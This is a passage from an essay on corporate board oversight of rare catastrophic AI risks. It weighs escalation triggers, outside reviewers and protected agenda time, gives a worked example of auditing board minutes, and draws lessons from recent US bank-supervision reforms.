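
Suppose the triggers go off 12 times a year and only one alarm is real. If the board held a two-hour meeting for each, it would spend 24 hours a year on alarms, as much time as it spends in all its regular meetings. Two directors could instead spend half an hour on each alarm and refer only the three most serious to the full board, which would then spend six hours on them. But if the two directors wrongly dismissed one real alarm in ten, there would be a 10% chance that the board never heard about the real one.

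A board can tolerate many false alarms if responding early to a real one saves enough money. In the earlier invented example, an hour of routine business was worth $20 million to the company, so a two-hour meeting about an alarm costs $40 million. If an early response to a real alarm saved $2 billion on average, the meetings would be worth holding as long as at least one alarm in 50 was real. This calculation leaves out the cost of pausing work during each alarm, which could be much larger than the cost of the meeting, and the effect of false alarms on how seriously staff and directors take later ones.

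### Comparing the measures

The times below are rough and assume the 24-hour calendar.

| Measure | Board time | Evidence | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine items in one vote | Saves about two hours a year | Minutes show many formalities; no test of what boards do with the time | No director takes an item off the list all year |
| Reserved hours | Six hours a year | Theory; boards have ignored their own charters | Sessions move or shrink, or end without a question or decision |
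| Separate safety committee | Mostly outside board meetings | Mixed results from banks | Other directors cannot explain the main danger |
| Short ranked reports | Saves reading time | ASIC's judgement | The order never changes, or an incident involves a danger the report left out |
| Safety officer and private sessions | About 15 minutes per meeting | A few small bank studies | Sessions are cancelled, or directors learn of a dispute only when the officer leaves |
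| Escalation triggers | Depends on false alarms | Disasters where no such rule existed | An incident comes before any alarm, or a threshold rises just before a model would cross it |
| Outside reviewers | An hour or two a year | METR's correction and one adviser's account | Managers see and change the findings first |
| Imagined failure | One 90-minute session | Experiments on explanations, not on disasters | The exercise leads to no new check |
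| Named contrary member | A few minutes per major decision | Discouraging experiments | The contrary case never changes a proposal |

Triggers and outside reviewers would probably help most when a warning exists but does not reach directors. If directors receive the warning but don't take it seriously, imagining a failure or having a director with real doubts is more likely to help. A board that adopts only the easiest measures, a single vote on routine items and shorter papers, will free up time but may fill it with other business.

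### Auditing a year of minutes

Directors may relabel ordinary agenda items and mistakenly believe they have protected time for rare risks. To check, they can have someone classify the items in a year of minutes and board papers. That person first has to define "rare catastrophic risk", so that a privacy lawsuit or a routine security report is not counted as one.

Two people should code the items separately. Suppose each marks 8% of the items as catastrophic risk, and they agree on 92% of all the items. That sounds good, but only half of the items each person marked as catastrophic risk were also marked by the other. By chance alone they would agree on

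0.08² + 0.92² = 85.3%

of the items. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that allows for chance, is (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46. Perfect agreement would be 1, so the coders need a clearer definition.

In an invented year, the board's eight meetings have 160 agenda items, and 12 of them concern rare catastrophic risks.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items | 12 of 160 | 7.5% |
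| Share deliberated | 3 of the 12 | 25% |
| Share forward-looking | 6 of the 12 | 50% |
| Median time from warning to discussion | Five warnings | 41 days |

The auditor finds the dates of the warnings in test logs, incident reports and staff messages, because the minutes would show only the warnings that reached the board. In this example, directors discussed four of the five warnings after 9, 20, 41 and 120 days, and never discussed the fifth. The fifth counts as the longest delay, so the median is 41 days. Leaving it out would lower the median to 30.5 days, making the board look better because it missed a warning. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about 30% in 41 days and more than double in 120.

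A long delay does not prove inattention, because the safety committee may have dealt with the warning or directors may have discussed it privately. The auditor should ask about each long delay and look for recorded reasons for waiting. The company secretary could also note when each discussion started and finished, so the auditor can calculate the share of time as well as the share of items.

Directors who know about the audit can raise the first three figures by adding agenda items and having more questions recorded. The delay is harder to manipulate because it is measured from a record made by staff, though managers could still discourage staff from calling something a warning. Outsiders rarely see a company's minutes, but an independent auditor could publish the four figures without revealing what directors said. A regulator with ASIC's power to demand documents could calculate the figures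 itself.

### Whether protected time becomes another routine

Protected time could become one more standing agenda item, with the same slides every quarter. American bank regulation shows how this can happen. By 2017 the Federal Reserve had identified 27 letters of guidance containing more than 170 expectations for boards, on subjects including farm lending and outsourcing. Many of these expectations may have been sensible on their own, but the Federal Reserve's review suggested that boards often spent significant time on them, possibly at the expense of core work such as deciding how much risk to take.

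The Federal Reserve proposed sending most of its examiners' findings to senior managers instead of to boards. The Federal Reserve (2021) revised 12 of the letters it reviewed, made nine inactive and kept six. Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance for large financial institutions* (2021) describes a clear trend towards fewer tasks.

Regulators went further in April 2026, when Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told the Federal Reserve's examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to focus excessively on procedures and documents. Examiners must also close a finding promptly once a bank has fixed the problem, without testing whether the fix lasts. According to the trade publication Bank Director, findings left open for a long time can distract directors by making the list of problems look longer.

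Two other regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, issued a joint rule on 27 August. It took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Examiners can still comment on lesser weaknesses, but the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) says they will not expect banks to present those comments to the board. The FDIC will also stop issuing "matters requiring board attention", according to Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

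Lighter supervision may give directors more time but also remove a reason to think about rare risks. The OCC and FDIC can now call a practice unsafe only if it has already done material harm, or is likely either to harm the bank's finances or to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. A disaster with a 1% chance each year may not meet that test. Examiners can demand attention to a problem under a somewhat looser standard, if they could reasonably expect it to cause such harm or risk. Even so, a bank's board may hear less from them about improbable dangers. At the American banks that later failed, talk of examiners increased years before talk of capital did.

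Critics of the rule argued that weak procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, according to the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). The two regulators replied that this did not match their experience, and cited the 2023 bank failures, including Silicon Valley Bank's, as a reason to focus on material financial risks. Michael Barr, a former head of supervision at the Federal Reserve, objected to the Fed's own overhaul, saying that cutting the time and resources for supervision would probably weaken accountability for poor practices, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach to Supervision*.

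It is not yet clear whether bank directors have used any time they gained to discuss rare risks. The 53.7% estimate comes from interviews in 2017, before most of these changes. Repeating those interviews would show whether the share has fallen.

This history is a reason for an AI company to give every protected item an expiry date. The Federal Reserve took three and a half years to move from its proposal to the revised letters. By METR's estimate, AI time horizons would grow more than 3,000-fold in that time if the trend held. Once a year, directors could review whether each reserved session had led to anything, such as a new test, a changed limit or a recorded reason for accepting the risk. If it hadn't, they could keep the hours but change the method, perhaps by replacing the managers' presentation with an outside reviewer or a discussion of an imagined failure. Cancelling the hours because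 no disaster had occurred would repeat the mistake of treating a clean record as proof of safety.
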